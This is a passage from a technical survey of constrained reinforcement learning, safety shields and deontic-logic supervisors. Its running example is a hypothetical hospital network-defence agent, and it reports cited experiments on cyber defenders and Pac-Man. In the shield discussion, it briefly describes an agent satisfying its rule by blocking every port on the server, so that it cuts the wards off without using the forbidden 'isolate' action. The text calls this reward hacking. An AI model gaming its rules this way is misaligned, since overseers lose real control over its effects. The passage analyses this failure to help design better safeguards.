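A rule for each act, by contrast, can miss the combined harm of several isolations in one night. The designer can require both, but a limit that must hold in every state needs a separate multiplier for each state, and estimating these multipliers usually means training another neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network For State-wise Safety In Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the standard update then causes severe oscillations in training. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial control systems, rejects a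 strict constrained MDP because a single lapse can damage equipment. It uses a shield that checks actions before the system carries them out.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

A designer can also limit how often serious harm occurs. For example, a probability limit might require that disruption exceed 20 units no more than 10% of the time. Value at risk expresses the same idea as a threshold. The 90% value at risk is the smallest amount that harm stays at or below at least 90% of the time. *Adaptive Insurance Reserving with CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (2025) explains that value at risk does not measure how severe the harm is beyond that threshold.

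Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. The earlier surgery example shows how this differs from expected harm. Isolation causes 3 units of harm on ordinary days and 53 on the one day in ten when surgeons need the records. In the second row of the table, surgery days are much worse.

| Harm on a surgery day | Average harm | 90% value at risk | CVaR, worst 10% |
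|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 8 | 3 | 53 |
| 503 | 53 | 3 | 503 |

Only CVaR focuses on the surgery patients, but it is still an average and depends on which cases the designer includes. If the agent isolates the server on only one alert in twenty, regardless of the day, the worst 10% of all alerts include many on which it did no harm. CVaR over all alerts then falls to 4, although the agent still sometimes cuts a surgeon off from the server. A limit of 20 would forbid isolation if applied to isolations alone, but allow it if applied to all alerts.

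Tail limits are also hard to train with. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the events that determine CVaR are the ones observed least often. In a batch of 100 practice alerts, the worst 1% is a single alert, so one unusually good or bad result can change the estimate considerably.

### Separate limits for each group

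An overall limit doesn't control who bears the harm. Suppose the hospital faces ten intrusions a month. The agent can contain each one either by disconnecting the wards, which causes 8 units of harm to inpatients, or by disconnecting the clinics, which causes 6 units to outpatients. An agent that minimizes total harm always disconnects the clinics.

| Limit per month | Clinics disconnected | Wards disconnected | Total harm | Intrusions left alone |
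|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 overall | 10 times | Never | 60 | 0 |
| 36 for each group | 6 times | 4 times | 68 | 0 |
| 24 for each group | 4 times | 3 times | 48 | 3 |

The limits of 36 spread the harm more evenly but increase the total by 8 units. The limits of 24 reduce disruption for both groups but leave three intrusions uncontained, and their victims may belong to either group. Lagrangian training would give each group its own multiplier, which would rise whenever that group exceeded its limit.

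Equal limits aren't necessarily fair. If the hospital had ten times as many outpatients as inpatients, equal limits would allow ten times as much harm per inpatient as per outpatient. The designer also has to decide which groups to include. People outside the hospital who share a blocked internet address have no protection unless the designer limits harm to them too. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein make this choice explicit in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*. They add a moral community, a philosophical term for those whose interests count, to the planning method described next.

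### A moral principle as a filter on policies

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) generalized the idea of a constraint. Its system has an ordinary MDP for the task and a separate moral principle, a function that labels each policy moral or immoral. The system chooses the highest-value policy among the moral ones. The principle applies to the entire policy, unlike an ethical governor, which examines only the next action.

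The researchers built simplified versions of three ethical theories:

- Divine command theory has a list of forbidden states. A policy is moral only if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one.
- Prima facie duties, which can conflict and outweigh one another, have penalties for neglect. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty stays within a tolerance. This is a constrained MDP, with the tolerance as d.
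- Virtue ethics uses recorded examples of good behaviour. A policy may take an action in a given state only if a moral exemplar took it in the same state.

These principles would lead the agent to act very differently in the hospital. If losing access to records were a forbidden state, the agent could never isolate the server. If it had to follow the recorded actions of administrators, it would have no permitted action during an intrusion unlike any of the recorded intrusions. Only the duties allow it to accept some disruption to prevent something worse, and they require a number for every penalty and for the tolerance.

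Linear programming can solve the problem exactly under all three principles. Its variables are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The expected total penalty is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its penalty, so the tolerance becomes a single linear inequality. However, the solver needs a complete model of the environment, and Svegliato and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the state fully. A defender on a real network has neither a complete model nor a full view of the state.

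They define the price of morality, the value lost by complying, as the largest difference over all starting states between the value of the best policy and that of the best moral policy. This measure covers only the task. In the hospital, an agent with no limit always isolates, and average intrusion harm is 1.0. A limit of 3 units raises that harm to 4.5. If the price were an average instead of a maximum, it would be 3.5 and would not include the 5 units of disruption that patients avoid.

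The experiments used a simulated self-driving car, although the paper also suggests a security robot that patrols a college campus. The car had to cross a city quickly, choosing its route and whether to drive below, at or above the speed limit. Pedestrian traffic was heavy 20% of the time and light otherwise. The table gives the price of morality on three routes, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics.

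| Moral principle | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: also normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars who drive cautiously | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars who also avoid highways and campuses | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

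The stricter list of forbidden states and the cautious exemplars reduce the car's performance by the same amount, because both lead it to drive at normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic. The designer's choices within each framework mattered more than the theory it represented. With a tolerance of 9, the car used all of that tolerance on the first road of the route shown in the paper, where it sometimes drove too fast. The average doesn't show that only pedestrians on that road faced the extra risk.

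Svegliato and colleagues also ran a study with seven experts in planning and robotics, none with experience in ethics. The car could speed in light traffic, or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average. It could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert tried to enforce these requirements once by changing the reward and once by defining duties and a tolerance. All the policies based on duties were optimal and met the requirements, while most of those based on rewards were too slow or broke the rules. Defining duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward.

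This is good evidence that a limit is easier to implement than a penalty when the requirement is already a limit. However, the sample is small, and the experts didn't have to decide how many violations were acceptable. Every policy based on duties committed exactly one violation, the most allowed. An optimizer will usually reach the limit if doing so improves the reward, so a designer shouldn't expect behaviour to stay well below d.

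Svegliato and colleagues suggest resolving conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy all their principles at once. There may be no such policy, in which case the method reveals the conflict but doesn't resolve it. For example, if hospital staff demanded no more than 1 unit of disruption per alert and privacy officers no more than 5 units of intrusion harm, no policy would meet both limits, because the lowest intrusion harm possible under the first limit is 7.9 units.

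### Limits on network defenders

Researchers have only recently applied constrained methods to cyber defence. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, used them in a system that repairs compromised servers and sets how many copies of a service to run. The system improved availability and reduced operating costs compared with earlier systems when tested against ten types of intrusion in an emulated network. For power systems, *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) derives how large penalties must be to keep violations within a chosen tolerance, and recommends raising the penalties if violations exceed that tolerance.

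Silva ran the most detailed test of limits on the disruption a defender itself causes. Five agents jointly defended the CAGE 4 network for 500 steps. In each episode they could restore machines at most 50 times, restore a machine without a visible alert at most 10 times and change firewall rules at most 20 times. These limits roughly represent the burdens on users, security analysts and network managers. Silva chose them as test values and doesn't recommend them for real networks.

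Silva compared MAPPO-GAT, a defender trained only on reward, with two constrained defenders. C-MAPPO-GAT added Lagrangian penalties and a cut-off meant to block further restorations once the allowance was used up. ACD³-GAT also tracked its remaining allowances, screened actions for predicted risk and included a term for the worst episodes.

| Defender | Average reward | Average restorations | Episodes over the limit of 50 |
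|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| MAPPO-GAT | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

Every defender that learned without explicit limits exceeded 50 restorations in every episode. C-MAPPO-GAT nearly always complied, and it never exceeded the limit in 120 further episodes on unfamiliar network layouts. But both constrained defenders earned less reward than one that did nothing. Silva argues that this loss is necessary because a hospital or company couldn't deploy a defender that breaks its limits. That is a fair objection to MAPPO-GAT, but the inactive defender also meets the limits, so the experiment doesn't show that a constrained defender can protect the network.

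ACD³-GAT averaged 48.2 restorations per episode, below the limit of 50, but exceeded the limit in about one episode in seven. A limit on the average alone would allow far more violations. For example, a defender that made 51 restorations in 98% of episodes and none in the rest would exceed the limit in almost every episode, yet its average would be just under 50. Silva acknowledges that the Lagrangian update controls expected harm, not the probability of exceeding the limit.

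Adding up restorations also hides who is affected. Since each restoration takes five steps, the agents could use all 50 restorations on one computer and keep its user offline for half the episode. The count may overstate the harm by including restorations that CAGE 4 discarded while the agent was busy.

Silva also tested a defender that was trained without any limits and learned only from the episodes with the worst rewards. It averaged 429.6 restorations and exceeded the limit every time. This is weak evidence about CVaR limits on harm, because the method focused on low reward rather than high disruption. The training batches for ACD³-GAT contained only eight episodes, so the "worst 10%" was a single episode.

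Silva gives no separate violation rate for training, but the table's results for each learned defender cover 600 episodes, the same number as three training runs of 200, so they probably describe training. If so, the cut-off must explain much of C-MAPPO-GAT's compliance, because this defender exceeded 50 restorations in only two of the 600 episodes, and a multiplier that starts at zero can't restrain the first episodes. Silva didn't test the penalties and the cut-off separately.

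Compliance with the restoration limit also doesn't guarantee compliance with the other limits. In another test of 100 episodes, Silva added a component to ACD³-GAT that predicted future violations and was supposed to reject any action that would exceed a limit. The defender exceeded the restoration limit in 5% of episodes but the firewall limit in 31%, with an average of 105 firewall changes against an allowance of 20.

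Without a cut-off, a constrained learner normally breaks its limits early in training. In ten training runs reported in *MC-CPO* (2026), which trains tutoring software, the constrained learner broke its limits at first and then almost never, while an unconstrained learner kept breaking them in nearly every episode. Early violations do no harm in a simulator, but a hospital that trained its agent on a live network would expose patients to them.

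## Shields that check each action before it is taken

A shield is a component outside the learned policy that blocks or replaces any action that would break a formal rule. Unlike a limit on expected harm, it works from the first training step, when the policy is still choosing actions almost at random. The ethical governor was an early, hand-built version. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield for a learning agent from a rule and a simplified model of the environment.

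### Computing the permitted actions

The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and X means "at the next step". In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the valve of a hot water tank. The formula G(level < 100) requires the tank to always hold less than 100 litres. Another part of the rule requires the valve, once opened, to stay open for at least three seconds.

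The model, called an abstraction, lists what the environment might do but gives no probabilities. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the abstraction allows:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as losing.
2. Mark a state as losing if, whatever the agent does there, the environment could push the game into a losing state.
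3. Repeat the second step until no more states change. The states that remain form the winning region.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The second step makes the shield plan ahead. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could let in 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93, even though a level of 94 breaks no rule. A hospital might similarly require that wards never go without patient records for more than two hours. If reconnecting the server takes 30 minutes, the shield would have to make the agent start reconnecting it after 90 minutes.

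A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that has finished training. Both kinds must stay in place after training, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation, always leaves at least one permitted action, and blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation. In their tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine game and the water tank, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. Penalties give no such guarantee. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested penalties of up to 1,000 per violation and found that larger ones made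 agents safer but did not ensure safety.

The proof holds only if the abstraction is right. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so when the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the algorithm counts the game as won and the shield permits every action from then on. On a network, an attack technique that the designer didn't foresee could therefore switch off the protection.

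### Permitting small risks

Absolute rules are often impossible to keep, since no defence reduces the chance of a successful intrusion to zero. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead block actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

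where δ is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 permits only the safest actions, and a value of 0 permits all of them.

Suppose the risk on the hospital's records server is that an intrusion succeeds. Its probability is p if the agent only monitors, 0.4p if it removes the suspect process and 0.05p if it isolates the server. Removal is therefore 8 times as risky as isolation, and monitoring is 20 times as risky. A shield with δ = 0.1 permits actions with up to 10 times the lowest risk, so the agent can remove the process or isolate the server. With δ = 0.2 the limit is 5 times the lowest risk, so the agent can only isolate the server.

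The probability p cancels out of the comparison, so the stricter shield would cut the wards off even at p = 0.01, when the alert is almost certainly false. If the designer instead defined the risk as wards losing their records, monitoring and removal would carry no risk in this simplified case, and any δ above zero would forbid isolation even during a certain intrusion. A relative threshold works well when one kind of harm matters, as in Jansen and colleagues' tests with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, but proportionality involves at least two kinds.

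Checking each action separately also doesn't control the total risk over many steps. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) set an absolute limit λ on the risk of each action. They prove that the risk over n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the agent starts in a safe state and never runs out of permitted actions. With λ at 1%, this bound is 63% after 100 steps.

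A designer could instead set a limit for the whole episode, but this causes a different problem. Suppose one alert arrives each night, equally likely to concern the wards' server or the clinics' server, and the hospital wants the probability of isolating a server on any night to be at most 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of isolation | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate neither server | 0 | Yes |
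| Isolate only the wards' server | 0.5 | Yes |
| Isolate only the clinics' server | 0.5 | Yes |
| Isolate either server | 1 | No |

On a night with a ward alert, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done about a clinic alert. If it permits isolation on both kinds of night, it fails to stop the last policy, which breaks the limit. If it forbids isolation on ward nights, it interferes with the second policy, and if it forbids isolation on clinic nights, it interferes with the third, although both comply with the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with this structure to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general both enforce the limit and leave every compliant policy alone.

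They propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about decisions it can't observe, and in their experiments it permitted only the actions an absolute shield would. An optimistic shield assumes the best, and it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is kept. A saturated shield stays within the limit and couldn't permit anything more without breaking it.

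There are usually many saturated shields. In the hospital, one would permit isolating only the wards' server, another only the clinics', and others would divide the allowance between the two. Mathematically, none is better than the others, although each protects different patients. Heck and colleagues build shields by going through a log of past decisions and permitting each one that still fits within the limit, so the result depends on the order of the log. If a ward alert came first, inpatients could bear the effects of every isolation.

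### Shields for uncertain states

A network defender rarely knows the true state, so its shield has to work from estimates. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), the shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in, however unlikely, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. This requires knowing which state changes are possible, but not how probable they are.

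The number of such sets grows extremely fast. If each of the 13 machines in CAGE 2 is either clean or compromised, the network has 8,192 states, and the number of possible sets of states has more than 2,400 digits. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the environment into parts and compute a smaller shield for each. They report that this works in environments about 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle. A network might be divided by zone. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses teams of agents that each have their own partial view of the environment, like the five defenders in CAGE 4.

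For the records server, a bigger problem than size is that the set of possible states includes both "clean" and "compromised" unless an alert is conclusive. A shield that must never isolate a clean server would therefore forbid isolation whether p is 0.01 or 0.99.

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to build a narrower set of possible states. The method tests a detector on examples with known answers, then has it return a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. In a simulation of aircraft taxiing, unsafe states were less likely with this shield than with one that used a single estimate.

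However, the 90% is an average over all cases, and most alerts are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are real. The detector returns "compromised" for 45 of the real ones and 50 of the false ones, and "clean" for the rest. It is right 94.5% of the time, above the promised 90%, yet 50 of the 95 isolations it permits would hit a clean server. The 90% figure also depends on future alerts resembling the test examples, and attackers can try to make sure they don't.

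*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) adjusts the policy's probabilities according to how likely each action is to be safe, instead of drawing a sharp line between safe and unsafe actions. Suppose the policy would isolate the server with probability 0.8 and remove the process with probability 0.2. Removing the process is always safe, but isolation is safe only if the server is compromised, which has a probability of 0.3. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.24 for isolation and 0.2 for removal. After rescaling, the agent isolates the server about 55% of the time, so the weak evidence of compromise makes isolation less likely but doesn't prohibit it.

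### A solver in the decision loop

Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) add a similar check to a network defender in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Their simulated network resembles a smart electricity grid, and its detectors give each device a risk score. The agent can change how many detectors are on, change the score above which it resets a device, reset devices or do nothing.

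Suppose it proposes switching on slightly more detectors:

1. Before execution, the solver looks for a specific set of detectors that carries out the proposal, stays within the expected energy limit and leaves at least a minimum number running on every device.
2. If no such set exists, the agent receives a penalty immediately. It does not execute the action, so the network stays as it was, and the agent proposes another action in the same time step.
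3. If the solver finds a set, the agent executes the action and the attacker makes its next move.
4. Afterwards, the program checks whether the energy actually used and the loss from resetting clean devices were tolerable. If either was too high, the agent receives a penalty. Otherwise it receives the normal reward.

The researchers tested the agent against three attackers on networks of 100 and 200 devices. The naive attacker spread from randomly chosen compromised devices. The stealthy attacker chose half as many devices, picked them strategically, and produced lower risk scores. The aggressive attacker behaved like the stealthy one but could use as many devices as the naive one. The attacker won by compromising half the network, and the defender won by removing it from every device. The trained agent won in 99% of cases. It stopped aggressive attackers within 25 to 27 steps, while stealthy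 ones lasted longer. Checking actions before execution increased the agent's reward by between 17% (against the naive attacker) and 70% (against the stealthy one).

These results support the mechanism, but the conditions checked beforehand concerned electricity and detector coverage, so they don't show that a solver can enforce an ethical rule. The condition closest to collateral harm, which concerned the loss from resetting clean devices, was checked only after the reset, when users had already lost their work. Dutta and colleagues explain that the agent can confirm whether a device was compromised only by resetting it. They report who won and how much reward the agent earned, but not how often it broke each condition.

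A designer could still move a condition about harm into the first check by using estimates. For example, the solver could reject any plan expected to reset more than one clean device. If a plan would reset three devices that were compromised with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the expected number of clean ones would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the plan would pass.

Dutta and colleagues' agent can also add its own conditions. If ending a particular connection repeatedly causes an intolerable loss, the agent adds a condition against ending it. But the loss has to occur several times first, so a hospital would want to list its most important connections in advance.

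### A shield for the records server

When the hospital agent's estimates are accurate, isolation minimizes expected harm only if p exceeds 0.5. A designer could turn this threshold into a rule:

G(p̂ < 0.5 → not isolate)

Here p̂ is the agent's estimate of p, and the arrow means "if … then". When the estimate is below 0.5, the shield allows only monitoring and removal.

This shield would correct for some badly chosen rewards, provided it replaces the forbidden action with a suitable one. As calculated earlier, an agent whose penalty for isolation is 1 instead of 8 isolates the server whenever p exceeds about 0.03. At p = 0.3, isolation leads to 8.6 units of expected harm. Replacing it with removal lowers the harm to 5.8, but replacing it with monitoring raises the harm to 12. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions so that the shield can use the highest-ranked permitted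 one, which here would be removal.

A **badly calibrated estimate** can make the shield permit the more harmful action or forbid the less harmful one, because the formula uses the estimate p̂ while expected harm depends on the true probability p. If only 30% of the alerts that the detector scores at 0.6 are real, the shield permits isolation, which causes 8.6 units of expected harm when removal would cause 5.8. If 70% of the alerts scored at 0.4 are real, the shield forbids isolation, and the agent accepts 12.2 units when isolation would cause 9.4. The agent obeys the rule in both cases, so a compliance audit would not detect the error.

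An attacker who learns the threshold can aim for a score below it, such as 0.45. The strongest response the shield then allows is removal, which lets 40% of intrusions through. After three attempts, the probability that at least one has succeeded is 78%, compared with 14% if the agent had isolated the server each time.

An unshielded agent that trusted the same score would also choose removal, so at first the shield makes no difference. But if attackers gather below the threshold, the score will understate how likely an alert is to be real. Suppose 100 alerts a year used to score 0.45, and 45 of them were real. If attackers add 55 disguised intrusions, 100 of the 155 alerts, or 65%, are real. Isolation would now cause less expected harm than removal (9.3 units against 11.3). An agent that kept learning from the outcomes could adapt, but a shield that uses the old scores would keep forbidding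 isolation until someone recalibrated them.

Attackers can learn to exploit a fixed defender without reading its rules. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave the CAGE 2 attacker a stealthier way to break in, which the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They then trained attackers by trial and error against defenders that didn't change. Suppose a defender starts with p = 0.3 and sees no alert, and false alarms never occur. The lack of an alert would lower p to 0.02 with 95% detection, but only to 0.28 with 10% detection. A defender that still assumed the old rate would only monitor, although removal would halve the expected harm. In the study, retraining the defenders against the new attackers made the attackers succeed less often. A shield's detector and model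 need similar updates.

An attacker can also raise p̂ by sending harmless but suspicious traffic. If p̂ reaches 0.7, the shield permits isolation, which cuts the wards off from their records even though nobody has broken in. Keeping the threshold secret would make both tricks harder, but it would prevent patients and staff from challenging it.

**A state in which every action is forbidden.** Suppose the hospital adds a second reasonable rule, that no response may leave more than 6 units of expected intrusion harm. At p̂ = 0.45, the two rules together rule out everything:

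| Action | Expected intrusion harm left | Forbidden by |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 18 | Second rule |
| Remove | 7.2 | Second rule |
| Isolate | 0.9 | First rule |

This happens whenever p̂ is above 0.375 and below 0.5. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that a permitted action always exists applies only inside the winning region. If the abstraction includes a possible alert with a score of 0.45, the starting state is outside that region and the algorithm finds no shield. This result is useful because the hospital discovers the conflict before it installs the agent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to models with uncertain probabilities. It proves that if a shield always permits at least one action, an agent that has complied so far can continue to comply whichever of the possible probabilities are true.

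If the conflict appears only once the agent is running, the agent needs a fallback. Jansen and colleagues' shield always permits the safest action, but "safest" is ambiguous when one rule protects the wards from disruption and the other from intruders. Scarbro and colleagues suggest stopping or handing control to a person. That may suit an aeroplane on a taxiway, which can stop, but the records server stays connected while an administrator reads the alert. Waiting therefore amounts to monitoring, which the second rule forbids. The designer could instead have the agent choose the least bad violation, a problem that logics of norms address directly.

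### Proving the rule and justifying it

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what people need. Shield synthesis is a method of verification. Nallur's 2020 survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls objective validation an unresolved problem for implemented ethics. Nallur adds that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional, and describes how a small typing error could reverse a robot's priorities. In the hospital, typing ">" instead of "<" would produce a shield that forbids isolation whenever an intrusion is likely, and the proof that the agent obeys the shield would be just as sound.

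Even without an error, an agent can satisfy the hospital formula while violating the principle behind it:

- On a day when surgeons need the records, isolation at p̂ = 0.6 causes 54.2 units of expected harm, compared with 10.6 for removal. The formula permits it.
- With the backup copy of the records described earlier, isolation is the least harmful option above p = 0.14, but the formula still forbids it below 0.5.
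- An agent that only monitors never breaks the formula, even at p = 0.8, when it leaves 32 units of expected harm.
- An agent that blocks every port on the server has cut the wards off without using the action called "isolate".

The last of these is a form of reward hacking, and training could make it common. The designer could instead forbid the effect of wards losing access when p̂ is below 0.5. The shield would then need a model that correctly predicts which actions have that effect.

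The proof is more valuable when the principle is already close to a formula. For example, the rule "Never act on a machine outside the hospital's authorised scope" depends on a list of systems and actions its operator has permitted, which the shield can check. The rule covers part of the principle of distinction, since it keeps the agent away from strangers' machines, and it doesn't require anyone to weigh harms. It still fails if the list is out of date.

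Designers could test a proportionality formula on the extreme cases where people agree. The hospital shield gives the accepted answers, forbidding isolation at p = 0.02 and permitting removal at p = 0.8, but a shield with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9 would give the same answers.

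## Norms written in logic

The shield for the records server enforced a single formula, but a hospital's actual policy would probably contain several connected norms:

- Nobody may interrupt the records server.
- An active intrusion that threatens patients overrides this prohibition.
- Anyone who interrupts the server must notify clinicians and restore service quickly.

The second norm conflicts with the first and takes priority over it. The third applies only after an interruption. All three depend on what counts as an interruption.

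Temporal logic, the language of most shields, is poorly suited to expressing duties that follow a breach. Suppose the designer writes G(not interrupt) and G(interrupt → notify). The first formula makes the second redundant, because an agent that never interrupts the server never has to notify anyone. If the agent interrupts it anyway, the combined formula is false from then on, whether or not the agent notifies the clinicians. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, explain that norms differ from ordinary constraints because they describe ideal behaviour, which an agent may fail to achieve.

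### Duties, exceptions and definitions

Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted. O(a / b) means that a is obligatory if b is true, while F and P stand for "forbidden" and "permitted". C(a, b) means that a counts as b.

| Norm | Notation |
|---|---|
| Do not interrupt the server | F(interrupt) |
| Interrupting is permitted if an intrusion threatens patients | P(interrupt / threat) |
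| Isolating the server counts as interrupting it | C(isolate, interrupt) |
| After an interruption, notify clinicians | O(notify / interrupted) |
| After an interruption, restore service | O(restore / interrupted) |

Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known system for expressing norms in logic, gives some strange results. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) reviews several. In one, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. By the same reasoning, a duty to restore a server implies a duty to restore it or delete its records. Two conflicting duties are worse, because they make everything obligatory.

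Defeasible deontic logic avoids the second problem by allowing one rule to defeat another. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless there is contrary evidence. A defeater can block another rule's conclusion but supports no conclusion of its own, which makes it suitable for permissions. The designer can also rank conflicting rules.

A proof works like a short argument. To prove that interrupting the server is forbidden, the program first finds a rule that supports this conclusion, here the general prohibition, and then looks for counterarguments. If no intrusion threatens patients, the exception doesn't apply and the prohibition stands. If one does, the exception blocks the prohibition unless a higher-ranked rule defeats the exception. The hospital could add such a rule for times when surgeons are using the records, which would restore the prohibition. *Stable Normative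 Explanations* (2023) describes how the logic can nest exceptions in this way to any depth.

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once someone has broken another duty. It is easy to confuse with an exception, as a standard puzzle about a cottage shows. The puzzle has three rules: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. As Hatschka and colleagues interpret it, a fence by the sea can be any colour because it doesn't break the first rule. In the hospital, by contrast, clinicians need to know when their records are unavailable, even if the interruption was justified. The designer should therefore make any interruption, justified or not, trigger the duty to notify them.

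### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached a theorem prover for this logic to an agent that had already finished training. At each step, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It receives the agent's state and a list of possible actions, and translates the state into facts such as "an intrusion threatens patients".
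2. It combines these facts with the norms to form a logical theory.
3. The prover, called SPINdle, derives what is obligatory and forbidden, and the supervisor removes the forbidden actions.
4. The agent's policy chooses the remaining action with the highest expected reward.
5. If no action remains, the supervisor scores every action and lets the policy choose among those with the highest score.

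At p = 0.6, the hospital agent would normally isolate the server. If the facts don't include a threat to patients, the supervisor forbids isolation and the agent removes the process instead. If they do, the agent is permitted to isolate the server but not required to.

The norms are separate from the policy, so the hospital can change them without retraining the agent. For example, an agent could evade the earlier shield by blocking every port on the server. The hospital could prevent this by adding a definition that counts blocking every port as interrupting the server, but only after someone noticed the problem.

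The score in the last step is the number of norms that apply minus the number the action defeats. This handles the earlier conflict at p̂ = 0.45, where one rule forbade isolation and another forbade both monitoring and removal. If the theory instead contains one prohibition for each action, every action defeats one prohibition while the other two apply, so each scores 2 − 1 = 1. The policy breaks the tie by choosing removal, which has the lowest expected harm (8.2 units), so the reward alone determines the choice.

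The score also depends on how the hospital drafts its norms. If it replaced the second rule with two, one about stolen records and one about disrupted treatment, monitoring and removal could each defeat two prohibitions. Isolation would defeat only one and would score best, even though the harms would be the same.

Hatschka and colleagues built an alternative supervisor that gives norms levels and weights. A norm at a higher level always takes priority, while weights allow several minor duties to outweigh one major duty. This keeps the outcome from depending accidentally on how the norms are worded, but the designer has to choose the weights and so must again decide how much one duty counts against another.

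### Results in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested their supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze had 97 food pellets and two ghosts that moved at random. The agent earned 10 points per pellet, lost a point per time step, and gained 500 for winning or lost 500 for losing. After eating a power pellet, it could earn 200 points by eating a ghost, but the norms forbade eating ghosts. The table shows results over 100 games for a policy that had learned to eat them.

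| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| As above, and avoid risky places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor prevented nearly all violations, but 100 games is too few to show that it prevents all of them. Hatschka and colleagues' results for the same supervisor work out to about 43 ghosts eaten over 1,000 games under the norm that forbids eating any.

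Some violations were unavoidable because the agent was trapped between two ghosts. Others happened when it reached a power pellet and a ghost at the same time. When the supervisor checked that move, the norm didn't yet apply, because the agent could not eat ghosts until it had eaten the pellet. A hospital agent could fail in the same way by isolating the server just before an emergency operation begins.

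The supervisor records every violation. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used these records to identify four places where the agent might be unable to comply, then added a norm that steered it away from them. This eliminated the remaining violations in their test but reduced the average score by about 5%. A hospital could use such records to find, for example, that its agent repeatedly has no acceptable option during backups.

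### Punishing what the prover forbids

An agent that learned without the norms may depend on actions that the supervisor later blocks. A defender that always isolated servers in training, for example, would have had little practice with anything else. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore used the prover during training. The agent received a second reward:

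compliance reward = −1 if the prover derives that the action is forbidden, and 0 otherwise

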